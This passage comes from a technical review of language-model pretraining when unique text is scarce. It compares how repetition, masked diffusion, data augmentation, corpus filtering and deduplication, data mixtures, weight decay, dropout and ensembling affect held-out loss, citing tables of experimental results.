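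- The diffusion model in the table had probably not finished learning. For 0.6 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens, the fitted law for diffusion puts the upturn at more than 500 epochs, and this model stopped at 120.

The evidence supports the claim that a well-regularized autoregressive model outperforms a diffusion model when both get the same moderate amount of compute and about five unique tokens per parameter. It doesn't show which would do better on a smaller corpus if each trained until it stopped improving. A direct test would use at most one unique token per parameter, tune the autoregressive model's dropout and weight decay, and train the diffusion model until it stops improving.

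### Which kinds of variety help

Shuffling tokens, like masking them, can make each epoch different. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained 278-million-parameter autoregressive models on text with its tokens reordered. They prepared up to 16 fixed orders, from the normal one to increasingly scrambled versions, and picked one at random for each passage in each epoch. With more orders, the models began overfitting later and had lower held-out loss on normally ordered text. With 16 orders, the model saw each passage in each order only about six times in 100 epochs, and its loss at the end approached that of diffusion.

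*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compares more of these changes in one set-up. The researchers trained a next-token model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, or half a unique token per parameter. They varied only the training task and measured held-out loss on ordinary next-token prediction. With plain training, the loss reached its lowest point after 16 epochs and then rose steadily.

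| Change to the training exercises | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Predict half of the passages from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half of the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict a token 1 to 5 places ahead, all equally likely | 4.016 | 32 |
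| Predict a token 1 to 5 places ahead, usually the next | 3.870 | 60 |
| Right-to-left, plus usually-the-next | 3.841 | 44 |
| Both of these, plus 5% random replacement | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement did better than masking at the same rate. The researchers attribute this to wrong tokens being harder to deal with than visible gaps, since the model has to work out from context which tokens don't belong. The mask symbol also never occurs in ordinary text, so training with it is less like the final task.

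More variety in the prediction task did not always help. Using five distances to the target equally often gave no improvement, because the model then trained on next-token prediction only a fifth of the time, compared with 64% in the version that usually picks the next token. Moving the middle of a passage to the end, so that the model fills it in after seeing both sides, lowered the minimum loss somewhat but did not delay overfitting, and by epoch 40 the loss was higher than the baseline's.

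Some methods also interfered with each other when combined. Random replacement at 15% and predicting a few tokens ahead each worked well alone, with losses of 3.841 and 3.870, but together they gave 3.995, barely better than the baseline. Predicting a distant token depends on the nearby tokens, which replacement corrupts. Lowering the replacement rate to 5% and adding right-to-left prediction gave the best result, a total improvement of 0.21, which makes perplexity about 19% lower. The gap to the baseline was almost the same after the usual final reduction of the learning rate.

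These results come from one small model on one corpus. All seven augmented models tested averaged higher than the baseline on five benchmarks (41.2 to 43.3% against 41.0%), but most of the scores were close to chance, so they add little evidence. The experiment also didn't include dropout, the regularization that worked best for Gao's group, so it doesn't show whether augmentation would still help a model that already used dropout.

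### Splitting the same text into different tokens

Chai and Xiong varied how the same training text was split into tokens. Their tokenizer builds tokens by merging frequent pairs of characters into longer pieces. BPE-dropout skips some of these merges at random, so a word like "repeating" might be one token in one epoch and "repeat" and "ing" in the next. This produces slightly more tokens, so training takes more compute. Chai and Xiong used a 5% skipping rate to train a 45-million-parameter model and tested it with the ordinary tokenization.

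| Epochs | Change in held-out loss from BPE-dropout (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Between 4 and 16 epochs, the loss rose by 0.218 without BPE-dropout and by 0.054 with it, so re-tokenizing removed about three-quarters of the rise. Turning BPE-dropout off for the last fifth of training, so that the model finished on ordinary tokens, lowered the loss by 0.015 at up to four epochs but raised it by 0.038 at sixteen. Chai and Xiong conclude that no single schedule is best for every number of epochs.

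Masked diffusion shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Varying the prediction task makes it harder, so the model learns less from the first few passes over the data, and the variation helps only when the model would otherwise start to memorize. In the BPE-dropout experiment, the variation went from hurting to helping between four and eight epochs. In Prabhudesai's runs, diffusion overtook the best autoregressive model only after using far more compute.

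### The objective, the inputs and the UL2 result

Most of diffusion's resistance to repetition seems to come from its varied inputs. Token dropout reproduced this resistance without changing the prediction task, and shuffled orders reproduced much of it. Predicting in any order, with context on both sides, may help further, but this is still unsettled. Ni's masking experiments suggest that it helps at about one unique token per parameter, while Gao's suggest that it doesn't at five tokens per parameter.

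For a developer, though, the choice of objective still has a large effect, because it determines how much the exercises vary by default. Plain next-token prediction gives the model identical exercises in every epoch, and models overfit soonest under it. These later comparisons support the 2023 study's claim that the objective is a strong factor more convincingly than the study's own test did.

The mixed objective UL2 made the damage worse in that test, but this is weak evidence against the benefit of variety because the baseline, span corruption, also varies the exercises. The two objectives differed mainly in how many tokens the model predicts per pass. On SQuAD, the score fell by 2.5 points with UL2 and by 1.9 with span corruption, a gap that chance could explain. Xue and colleagues also note that they ran UL2 without the dropout used in its original recipe, which may have lowered its scores.

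Span corruption behaved much like masked diffusion. The smallest T5 model's validation accuracy did not fall during its 256 epochs on the smaller subset. The fitted law predicts the upturn at roughly 250 epochs for a diffusion model and dataset of that size. No group has yet trained span corruption, masked diffusion and next-token prediction side by side on the same repeated text.

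## Comparing corpora of different quality

Xue and colleagues called data quality a weak factor after a single swap of corpora, C4 for Wikipedia. Later groups have compared many more kinds of text. Their results look contradictory until we separate three properties that the word "quality" runs together:

- **One-pass yield** is how good a model a developer gets from a single pass over a given number of tokens.
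- **Repeatability** is how slowly the corpus loses value as the model trains on it again.
- **Predictability** is how low a loss even an excellent model could reach on the text. Code follows strict rules and reuses the same words, so it is more predictable than a novel.

People filter corpora because a model learns more per token from one pass over the filtered text, but repeating that text does not necessarily hurt the model less than repeating unfiltered text.

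### Web corpora with looser and stricter filters

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared C4 with two newer web corpora. The larger is a reproduction of RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered collection of Common Crawl pages. The smaller, DCLM-baseline, is the tenth of the larger corpus that a small classifier scored highest for quality.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion unique tokens for increasing numbers of epochs. They tested every model on the same held-out C4 text so that differences in how predictable the corpora are would not affect the comparison. The gains from extra epochs shrank in much the same way on all three corpora. Diminishing returns were harder to see in average accuracy on 22 language tasks, but again the better corpora did not seem to tolerate more repetition than the worse ones.

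Stricter filtering therefore had little effect on repeatability in these runs, but it had a large effect on the final model. A developer with enough compute for one pass over RefinedWeb could instead make ten passes over DCLM-baseline, which leaves out nine-tenths of the text. Fang and colleagues found that the ten passes produced the better model at every compute budget they tried. In the largest runs, a 12.6-billion-parameter model processed 252 billion tokens, so ten epochs meant about 25 billion unique tokens, or two per parameter. The filtered corpus's advantage was even larger on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

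This result depends on raising weight decay along with the number of epochs and on training the model enough for its size. At a fixed total of training tokens, DCLM-baseline could be repeated for more epochs before losing its advantage over a single pass of RefinedWeb when there were more total tokens per parameter. Enlarging the model without adding tokens lowered that number of epochs, while enlarging both together did not consistently change it. With too few unique tokens for the model's size, repeating the filtered text could do worse than one pass over the whole corpus.

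Fang and colleagues also caution that their result does not show the smaller corpus is always better. If text is far scarcer than compute, they expect a couple of passes over all of RefinedWeb to beat a very large number of passes over its best tenth.

### The same grid on educational text

Benchmark accuracy is a rough measure of how much a corpus can be repeated without harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* provides a more precise one. It reruns its scaling study with the same training settings on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and refits every formula.

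The coefficient P of the one-constant penalty, which measures the damage per repeat for a given ratio of parameters to unique tokens, was 0.0218 on FineWeb-Edu and 0.0230 on FineWeb. This 5% difference is smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.002 in the FineWeb estimate. Varying the weight decay over the tested range changed P by a factor of 29.

The four-constant penalty gives nearly the same results on both corpora. The table compares the two sets of fitted constants for a model with 500 million parameters trained on 400 million unique tokens, with losses in nats per token.

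| Epochs | FineWeb: penalty | FineWeb: predicted loss | FineWeb-Edu: penalty | FineWeb-Edu: predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.417 | 0 | 3.093 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 2.995 | 0.042 | 2.672 |
| 8 | 0.190 | 2.991 | 0.181 | 2.670 |
| 16 | 0.680 | 3.371 | 0.672 | 3.057 |

The loss on educational text is about 0.32 lower in every row, and the penalties for repeating data differ by less than a tenth between the two corpora. On both, the model barely improves between four and eight epochs and is much worse by sixteen.

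Much of the lower loss may only mean that educational pages are easier to predict, since about half of the difference comes from the drop in the floor E from 1.838 to 1.686. The rerun is strong evidence about repeatability, and Fang's benchmark scores are strong evidence about one-pass yield, but each is weak evidence about the other property.

### Predictable text degrades faster

Differences between kinds of text are larger than the difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which are both collections of English web pages. Chai and Xiong trained a separate model of about 54 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on each of the seven sources in SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus that includes web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. They trained each model on 200 million unique tokens for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs and tested it on held-out text from the same source.

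Repetition lowered the loss on every source up to four or eight epochs, after which the results differed by source. By sixteen epochs, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen.

The size of the rise followed how predictable the source was. Chai and Xiong measured this by unigram entropy,

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w),

where p(w) is the share of all tokens in the source that are the token w. If four tokens each made up a quarter of a text, H would be 2 bits. Text that draws on few tokens has a low H, and text with a wide vocabulary has a high one. The correlation between H and the rise in loss was −0.89. When they reassigned the seven entropy values to the sources in every possible way, a correlation that strong was rare (p = 0.008). Compressing the text with an ordinary file-compression program, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer,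 ranked the sources in the same order.

Seven sources with one run each is a small sample, and sources that differ in entropy also differ in other ways, such as how often whole passages recur. But Chai and Xiong's larger code models also did best with fewer epochs than their web models. Wang and Kanamori's mixture results are consistent with this. Their 80-million-parameter model did best with three times as many passes over Wikipedia as over formal mathematics, which is probably more predictable.

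One possible explanation is that a token count overstates how much there is to learn from predictable text. A million tokens of code compress to a smaller file than a million tokens of fiction, so the code contains less information for the same U, and a model may run out of things to learn from it sooner. Nobody has tested whether measuring compressed size instead of counting tokens would remove the differences between sources.

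The source of the repeated text makes little difference at low repeat counts. Chai and Xiong tested web pages, scientific papers, books, code and Wikipedia, and found that with 1 billion unique tokens, a second epoch gave 98 to 101% of the benefit of doubling the fresh text on all five. The sources also differed little when only part of the training data repeated. In the runs that repeated half of the training tokens eight times, the 45-million-parameter model's excess loss was 0.034 on code and 0.032 on web pages. With a training budget less than a quarter as large, the excess loss was lower on code, at 0.062 compared with 0.069 on web pages.

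The choice of corpus hardly affects how much repetition hurts if the corpora are different selections of web text, or if a model trains on almost any text for two epochs. A limit measured on web pages is not a reliable guide to training on code for eight or sixteen epochs.

### Duplicates inside the corpus

Web corpora contain duplicates even before a model repeats them, whereas the comparisons so far cover only repetition of the whole corpus. The duplicates remain because the makers of these corpora usually remove them only within separate portions of the data. The share of duplicates grows with the corpus. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of the documents in one version of DCLM-baseline were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, compared with 83% in a version that drew on 20 times as many crawl files. Only about one document in six in the larger version is distinct, so a single epoch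 shows the model much of the text several times.

Removing the duplicates lowered quality. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens that they selected in different ways from the full 3.8-trillion-token corpus.

| How the 138 billion tokens were chosen | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of duplicates, with every copy kept | 34.1 | 25.1 |
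| One copy of each document, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| A random sample of all documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Only documents with at least seven copies, one copy of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| The best-scoring documents, one copy of each | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| The best-scoring documents, up to four copies, more for higher scores | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| The best-scoring documents, four copies of each | 44.6 | 38.5 |

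Keeping every copy gave by far the worst model, so unplanned repetition also does harm. However, a plain random sample beat a sample from the deduplicated corpus, especially on MMLU. Both samples contain few duplicates because they are small compared with the corpus, but the plain sample is more likely to include documents with many copies. Documents that other websites often copy tend to be good. The fourth row supports this, because training only on the most copied documents did about as well as training on a plain sample, even though it discarded over 96% of the corpus.

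The "best-scoring" rows rank each document by its classifier score and by its number of copies, and use the worse of the two ranks. With trillions of tokens to choose from, one copy of each top document was the best choice. To make text scarce, the group then again selected 138 billion tokens, but from a pool of only 280 billion, including its natural duplicates. Even the most varied selection from this pool repeated each document about three times. The best selection used up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest. It scored 41.2 on the 22 tasks, compared with 40.4 both for the most varied selection and for five copies of each top document.

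Fang and colleagues also checked whether deduplication helps a model that trains for several epochs. They compared models of about 12 billion parameters trained on random subsets of DCLM-baseline with models of the same size trained on random subsets of a deduplicated version, keeping total training tokens the same.

| Epochs | 22 tasks, original | 22 tasks, deduplicated | MMLU, original | MMLU, deduplicated |
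|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 58.6 | 57.9 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 | 51.4 |

Fang's group reads the table as favoring the original dataset at low repeat counts and the deduplicated version at high ones. The evidence for an advantage at high repeat counts is thin. The deduplicated version leads in one of eight comparisons, by half a point, and on MMLU both versions lose exactly 5.4 points between one and ten epochs. A safer conclusion is that deduplication made little difference to how much repetition hurt at this scale. The group suspects that it would matter more in larger runs.

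### Mixing scarce text with fresh web text

Wang and Kanamori's runs mixed a scarce corpus with plentiful web text, so that only the scarce part repeated. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, with 101 to 805 million parameters. If a share h of the training tokens comes from the scarce corpus, the number of passes over it is

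r = h × D / U,

where U counts only the scarce corpus's unique tokens and D is the total number of training tokens, fresh text included. In their main experiments the scarce corpus was German text, cut to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and the fresh text was English.

As the number of passes over the German data grew, the loss on German fell at first, then rose if there were too many passes. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20. For a 101-million-parameter model with 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% of about 10 billion tokens, or about 19 passes.

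Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the four-epoch rule, but that rule does not give the number of passes with the lowest loss. Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison. It trained only on a fixed corpus of web text, also with half a unique token per parameter, and its loss was lowest at about 3.6 epochs. Mixing in fresh text therefore seems to raise the tolerable number of passes several-fold, although the two models differ greatly in size. The fresh text probably helps by continuing to improve the model's general skills and by discouraging memorization. When Sedova's group had unlimited German text, mixing in English brought no benefit.

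The pattern was much the same whether the scarce text was French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia or scientific papers. With more than one scarce source, however, the best number of passes depended on how much scarce text there was. In runs that mixed Wikipedia and scientific papers with web text, it was about 30 for the smallest sets and below 7 for the largest. This difference comes partly from the design, because scarce text could fill at most 60% of the 30 billion training tokens. The largest sets had 3 billion unique tokens, so the model could make at most six passes over them.

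The group summarized its runs with a law that counts the two kinds of text separately:

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h, where D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D′.

Here D′ is the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues applied to the scarce corpus, τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a generic one, and γ × h is a penalty for making the mixture less varied. Fresh tokens never lose value in this law, so D_eff keeps growing after the scarce corpus stops adding to it. When fitted to the first half of training, the law explained 95% of the variation in the second half for German and 71% for mixtures of better and worse web text. The median waste of training tokens from using the law's recommended share instead of the best one was 26%, compared with 88% for a law that treats repeated tokens as new.

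Like other effective-data laws, this one cannot reproduce the rising curves that the group observed at high r.

### Better text or more of it

A stricter quality filter leaves better documents but fewer of them, so training repeats them more often. *InfoLaw* (2026) starts from the idea that good text becomes less useful with each repeat, until it is no better than new mediocre text. Its formula gives each quality level an initial value per token that decays exponentially with repetition.

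Sedova and colleagues measured this trade-off directly. They scored the pages of an unfiltered DCLM pool with a classifier and mixed pages from a chosen quality band with fresh, unselected pages from the pool. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. They tested 101-million-parameter models on the high-quality text used to train the classifier.

The strictest filter, which kept only the top 1% of pages, was the worst choice. The loss soon rose unless those pages made up only a tenth of the mixture, and even then the models overfit after about the first tenth of training. Pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles could make up 40% of the mixture. The 95th-to-99th band gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader 90th-to-99th band did better. At 30 billion tokens, the broader band reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. With every band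 five times larger, the 95th-to-99th band kept its lead for about 14 billion tokens. The best filter therefore becomes looser as compute grows relative to the available text, which Fang and colleagues expected but did not test.

Small experiments are misleading about how much scarce text to include in training, because the best share changes with the training budget. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed FineWeb with either 117 million tokens of well-rated Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. For each model size, they searched for the share of scarce text that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same source. The best share fell as the training budget grew, following a similar path for both sources.

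A developer who tunes the mixture on a run one-sixteenth as long as the full run gets the wrong answer, because the scarce text repeats only one-sixteenth as often at the same share. Zhou and colleagues corrected this by also cutting the scarce corpus to a sixteenth of its size, which keeps the number of repeats the same. The table shows how far the best FineWeb share in each short run was from the best share in the full run. An error of 0.85 means, for example, that the best share was 10% in the short run and 95% in the full run.

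| Parameters | Wikipedia, ordinary short run | Wikipedia, repeats matched | Biomedical, ordinary short run | Biomedical, repeats matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Matching the repeats worked well for every model except the smallest, for which it increased the error. Its main advantage is that it uses less of the training budget. For the largest model on Wikipedia text, running ordinary experiments at two lengths and extending the trend gave an error of 0.09, about as good as the matched run's 0.10, but used 19% of the full training budget instead of about 6%.

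The success of the matched runs is surprising given Chai and Xiong's formula for whole-corpus repetition. The shortened run repeats the scarce text as many times but has a sixteenth as much of it per parameter, so by that formula repetition should hurt it about sixteen times more, and the best share should be quite different. In the larger models, the best share changed by only 0.05 to 0.20. Sedova's group likewise found that overfitting began at about the same r whatever the size of the scarce corpus. When most of the text is fresh, the number of repeats may be a better guide than unique tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's own mixtures are consistent with this, since the damage in them grew much more slowly with the formula's variable than it did when the whole corpus repeated.

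### Dirtier text

All the corpora that these studies repeated had already been filtered. Even RefinedWeb, the most lightly filtered corpus in Fang's comparison, excludes much of the raw crawl. Sedova's unselected pages were rougher, but the models processed each of them only once. The finding that quality has little effect on repeatability therefore covers only lightly to heavily filtered text, and it may not hold for raw web pages, with their menus, spam and garbled characters.

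Muennighoff and colleagues came closest to testing this in 2023. They removed further duplicates from C4 and found that the best number of epochs for their 146-million-parameter model stayed the same, although its loss was higher. They also ran some experiments on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, and concluded that their results carried over to corpora with different amounts of duplication. This doesn't show whether the results hold for text that is bad in other ways.

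Existing evidence is conflicting about how repetition would affect training on raw text. Menus and boilerplate are highly predictable, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest that predictable text degrades faster. Garbled text is unpredictable, so a model can lower its loss on random characters only by memorizing them. In the linear-regression theory of Yan and colleagues, noise in the data sets the limit on what repetition can achieve. By unigram entropy, garbled text would appear resistant to repetition, because the metric measures how varied the tokens are, not whether the context helps predict them. A useful experiment would train on raw and filtered pages from the same crawl, with equal numbers of unique tokens, and compare how the loss on a common test set changes with the number of epochs.

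## Changing the training recipe

Most of the evidence that repetition hurts larger models more comes from models trained with little or no regularization. Xue and colleagues turned off dropout for their ranking experiments, Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and the main grid in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* used the usual weight decay of 0.1. If stronger regularization removes the harm, the effects of parameter count and dataset size depend partly on the training recipe, and a developer can change them.

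### How dropout and weight decay work against memorization

Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at every training step, often a tenth of them, and turns them all back on when training ends. To reproduce a passage word for word, a network needs many units to respond in one exact combination, and dropout keeps breaking that combination. Dropout disrupts general patterns less, such as the agreement of verbs with their subjects, because many overlapping groups of units can produce them. It also slows learning, since part of the network is missing at every step.

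At each step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. Patterns that run through the whole corpus repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, which makes up for the shrinkage. A detail from a single passage gets one push per epoch and fades in between. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 million training tokens, or about 760 steps per epoch. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that gets no further push loses about 7% of its size over an epoch. At a decay of 3.2, the best setting for their largest model, it loses about 91%.

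The shrinkage weakens as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. This may be why Kim and colleagues saw models trained with strong weight decay learn slowly at first and then improve quickly near the end. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the gap between a model's loss on new text and on training text narrows steadily as weight decay rises, which is direct evidence of less overfitting.

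### Dropout in the T5 experiments

Xue and colleagues measured how often a T5-Base model correctly guessed hidden tokens in held-out text. It scored 64.5% after training on ample fresh text and 61.7% after training repeatedly on the same 2²⁷ tokens. Dropout raised the score with repeated data to 62.9%, recovering 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost, but lowered the score with ample text to 63.6%. They suspect that this decrease is why most large models of the time, including GPT-3 and Chinchilla, did not use dropout.

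With dropout in both runs, the gap between fresh and repeated text shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.7, but 0.9 points of that reduction come from the fresh run getting worse. When the group left dropout off for the first sixteenth of the steps, the model learned faster early on and finished about as well as one trained with dropout throughout.

They also tried adding other methods to dropout. Randomly skipping parts of the network gave 63.0%, and label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for other answers, gave 62.6%. The run with weight decay failed numerically and produced no score, so the finding that only dropout clearly helps essentially doesn't cover weight decay.

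Dropout needed more careful tuning at 2.8 billion parameters. At a rate of 10%, accuracy still fell late in training, so the model needed 20 or 30%. Although the study ranked parameter count as a strong cause of damage, with a tuned dropout rate accuracy on 2²⁷ tokens kept improving as models grew to 2.8 billion parameters. By the group's estimate, that much text is enough to train only a 16-million-parameter model in one pass, about 175 times smaller (the paper gives the ratio as 1,700). Models trained on fresh text still performed substantially better.

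### Weight decay and the number of epochs

Fang and colleagues varied weight decay and the number of epochs together in their 12.6-billion-parameter models, keeping total training tokens fixed. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, and higher is better.

| Epochs | Default decay (0.0316) | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
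| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling weight decay from the default raised the score by 0.034 at ten epochs and lowered it by 0.003 at one. Ten epochs scored 0.061 below one epoch at the default setting, but 0.027 below when each epoch count used its best setting, so better regularization removed more than half of the damage. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of repeats. This rule is only approximate, since for ten epochs it gives about three times the default, which scored lower in their table than twice the default.

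Their default weight decay is a third of the 0.1 that other groups treat as standard. Because the shrinkage also depends on the learning rate, a weight decay that works in one recipe may be too weak or too strong in another. Gao and colleagues found that 0.1 did not stop autoregressive models from overfitting, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value they tried. But when Ni and colleagues trained on 96 billion fresh tokens, removing weight decay made both autoregressive and diffusion models learn faster.

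### A smaller penalty and a worse first epoch

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their grid at stronger weight decays and refitted P, the overfitting coefficient in their one-constant law, for each setting. The table's last column applies their fitted one-pass constants to a 250-million-parameter model trained once on 6 billion tokens.

| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient P | One-epoch loss |
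|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 2.823 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 2.853 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.973 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.560 |

A decay of 1.0 cuts P by 70%, but the model is clearly worse when text is plentiful. At 3.0, the penalty for repetition almost vanishes, but the one-epoch loss is so high that the setting is worth using only when text is very scarce and compute is abundant.

The four-constant version of the law shows how this changes the comparison between model sizes. These are its predicted losses for 400 million unique tokens:

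| Epochs | 125 million parameters, decay 0.1 | 125 million, decay 1.0 | 500 million, decay 0.1 | 500 million, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.692 | 3.728 | 3.417 | 3.420 |
| 4 | 3.231 | 3.331 | 2.995 | 3.031 |
| 8 | 3.105 | 3.221 | 2.991 | 2.946 |
| 16 | 3.071 | 3.155 | 3.371 | 2.955 |

At sixteen epochs, the smaller model leads by 0.30 at a decay of 0.1 but trails by 0.20 at a decay of 1.0. The small model hardly overfits, so the stronger decay only hurts it in this range.

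The penalty still depends on size, however. Under the fit for a decay of 1.0, doubling the parameters multiplies the penalty by about 2.6, almost the same as at 0.1, but doubling the unique text cuts it by about 63% instead of 45%. Doubling both leaves the penalty roughly unchanged, whereas at 0.1 it rises by 40%. The disagreement over whether unique tokens per parameter are enough to predict the damage may therefore depend partly on regularization.

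Lovelace and colleagues used the law to predict the compute budget at which strong decay (1.0) overtakes standard decay (0.1), then trained the models it recommended for each setting. For 250 million unique tokens, the predicted crossover was about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At that budget, perplexity was 22.93 with strong decay and 23.38 with standard decay, and at 10¹⁹ FLOPs the gap widened to 20.34 against 23.13. For 500 million tokens, the predicted crossover was about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Standard decay was slightly better at that budget, but at three times the budget strong decay was better, with a perplexity of 16.63 against 18.16.

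For 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a weight decay of 1.0 also changed the scaling law's recommendation from 3 billion parameters and two epochs to 1 billion parameters and six epochs. The advice to use extra compute to train a much larger model for very few epochs therefore applies most strongly to weakly regularized training.

### Tuning the recipe for every model size

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed corpus if compute were unlimited. They trained next-token models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. In the standard recipe, they held weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model performed worse than the 600-million-parameter one, and a tenfold increase in size never lowered the loss by as much as 0.1.

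They then also tuned weight decay. They started from a reasonable guess, raised and lowered each setting in turn, moved to any better combination, and stopped when no single change helped.

| Parameters | Epochs | Weight decay | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 |

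With these settings, the loss fell each time model size increased, following roughly 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, the largest model's loss is within about 0.04 of the limit for an infinitely large model, so increasing model size no longer hurts, but the gains soon become small. The standard recipe never got the loss below 3.75.

Kim and colleagues calculated how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. Matching the limit of 3.43, which is extrapolated to infinite model size, would take 2.29 times as much text, and matching the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained would take 2.09 times as much. When they repeated the study on up to 1.6 billion tokens, loss fell with data at nearly the same rate under every recipe. Better regularization therefore acts much like a larger corpus and does not make corpus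 size less important.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model had 16 layers and the 600-million one had 24, which may partly explain why the larger model did poorly under the standard recipe. Strong regularization isn't always useful. Weight decay did not help when Kim's group continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, with different starting weights and data orders. The developer averages the models' scores for each next token. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as more models of that size were added.

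The best settings for a member of an ensemble differed from the best settings for a single model. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay lowered the ensemble's limiting loss to 3.27, even though each member overfitted more. Letting both the number and the size of the members grow gave an estimated limit of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. To match the best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text.

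Yang and colleagues explain why members can train for longer. In their simplified model, the error of an ensemble with K members is

shared error + (one member's error − shared error)/K.

The members of an ensemble share some error because they all learn from the same limited data, and this shared error stays bounded as training continues. The rest of the error differs between members. It grows late in training but partly cancels in the ensemble's average, so a larger ensemble can often train longer before its loss rises. In runs on 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models reached a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide, with about the same compute.

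Total parameter count also doesn't fully explain the harm from repetition. An ensemble of five models has five times as many trained weights as one model, yet repetition hurts it less. The harm seems to depend on how many weights train together. In an early experiment, Kim's group trained ten models jointly, as parts of one network, and gained only 0.02 over a single model.

Running several models takes more compute each time they are used, so Kim and colleagues had an eight-model ensemble generate text and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size.

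### Masked inputs on top of strong weight decay

Xu and colleagues, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether random masking still adds anything once weight decay is strong. They first applied strong decay to the comparison between next-token and masked diffusion models, on 100 million tokens:

| Parameters | Next-token, decay 0.1 | Diffusion, decay 0.1 | Next-token, tuned decay | Diffusion, same strong decay |
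|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

With strong weight decay, diffusion lost its lead over next-token training, even at only 0.15 to 0.7 unique tokens per parameter. This comes close to the direct test that the earlier comparisons lacked. Much of diffusion's measured advantage came from comparing it with an under-regularized next-token model. The result doesn't show that next-token training is better, because the diffusion loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood and the group did not tune diffusion's weight decay separately.

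The group then added a second term to ordinary next-token training. The model predicts each passage once as it stands and once with up to half of its tokens hidden at random, and the second loss counts 40% as much as the first. This roughly doubles the computation in each step. The added term lowered the loss at every model size and with every random seed, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. On code, it lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.020. Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

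The benchmark evidence is weaker. The main result is a 10-point gain on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the baseline scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

To describe losses under tuned recipes, the group proposed a law that ties model size and data together:

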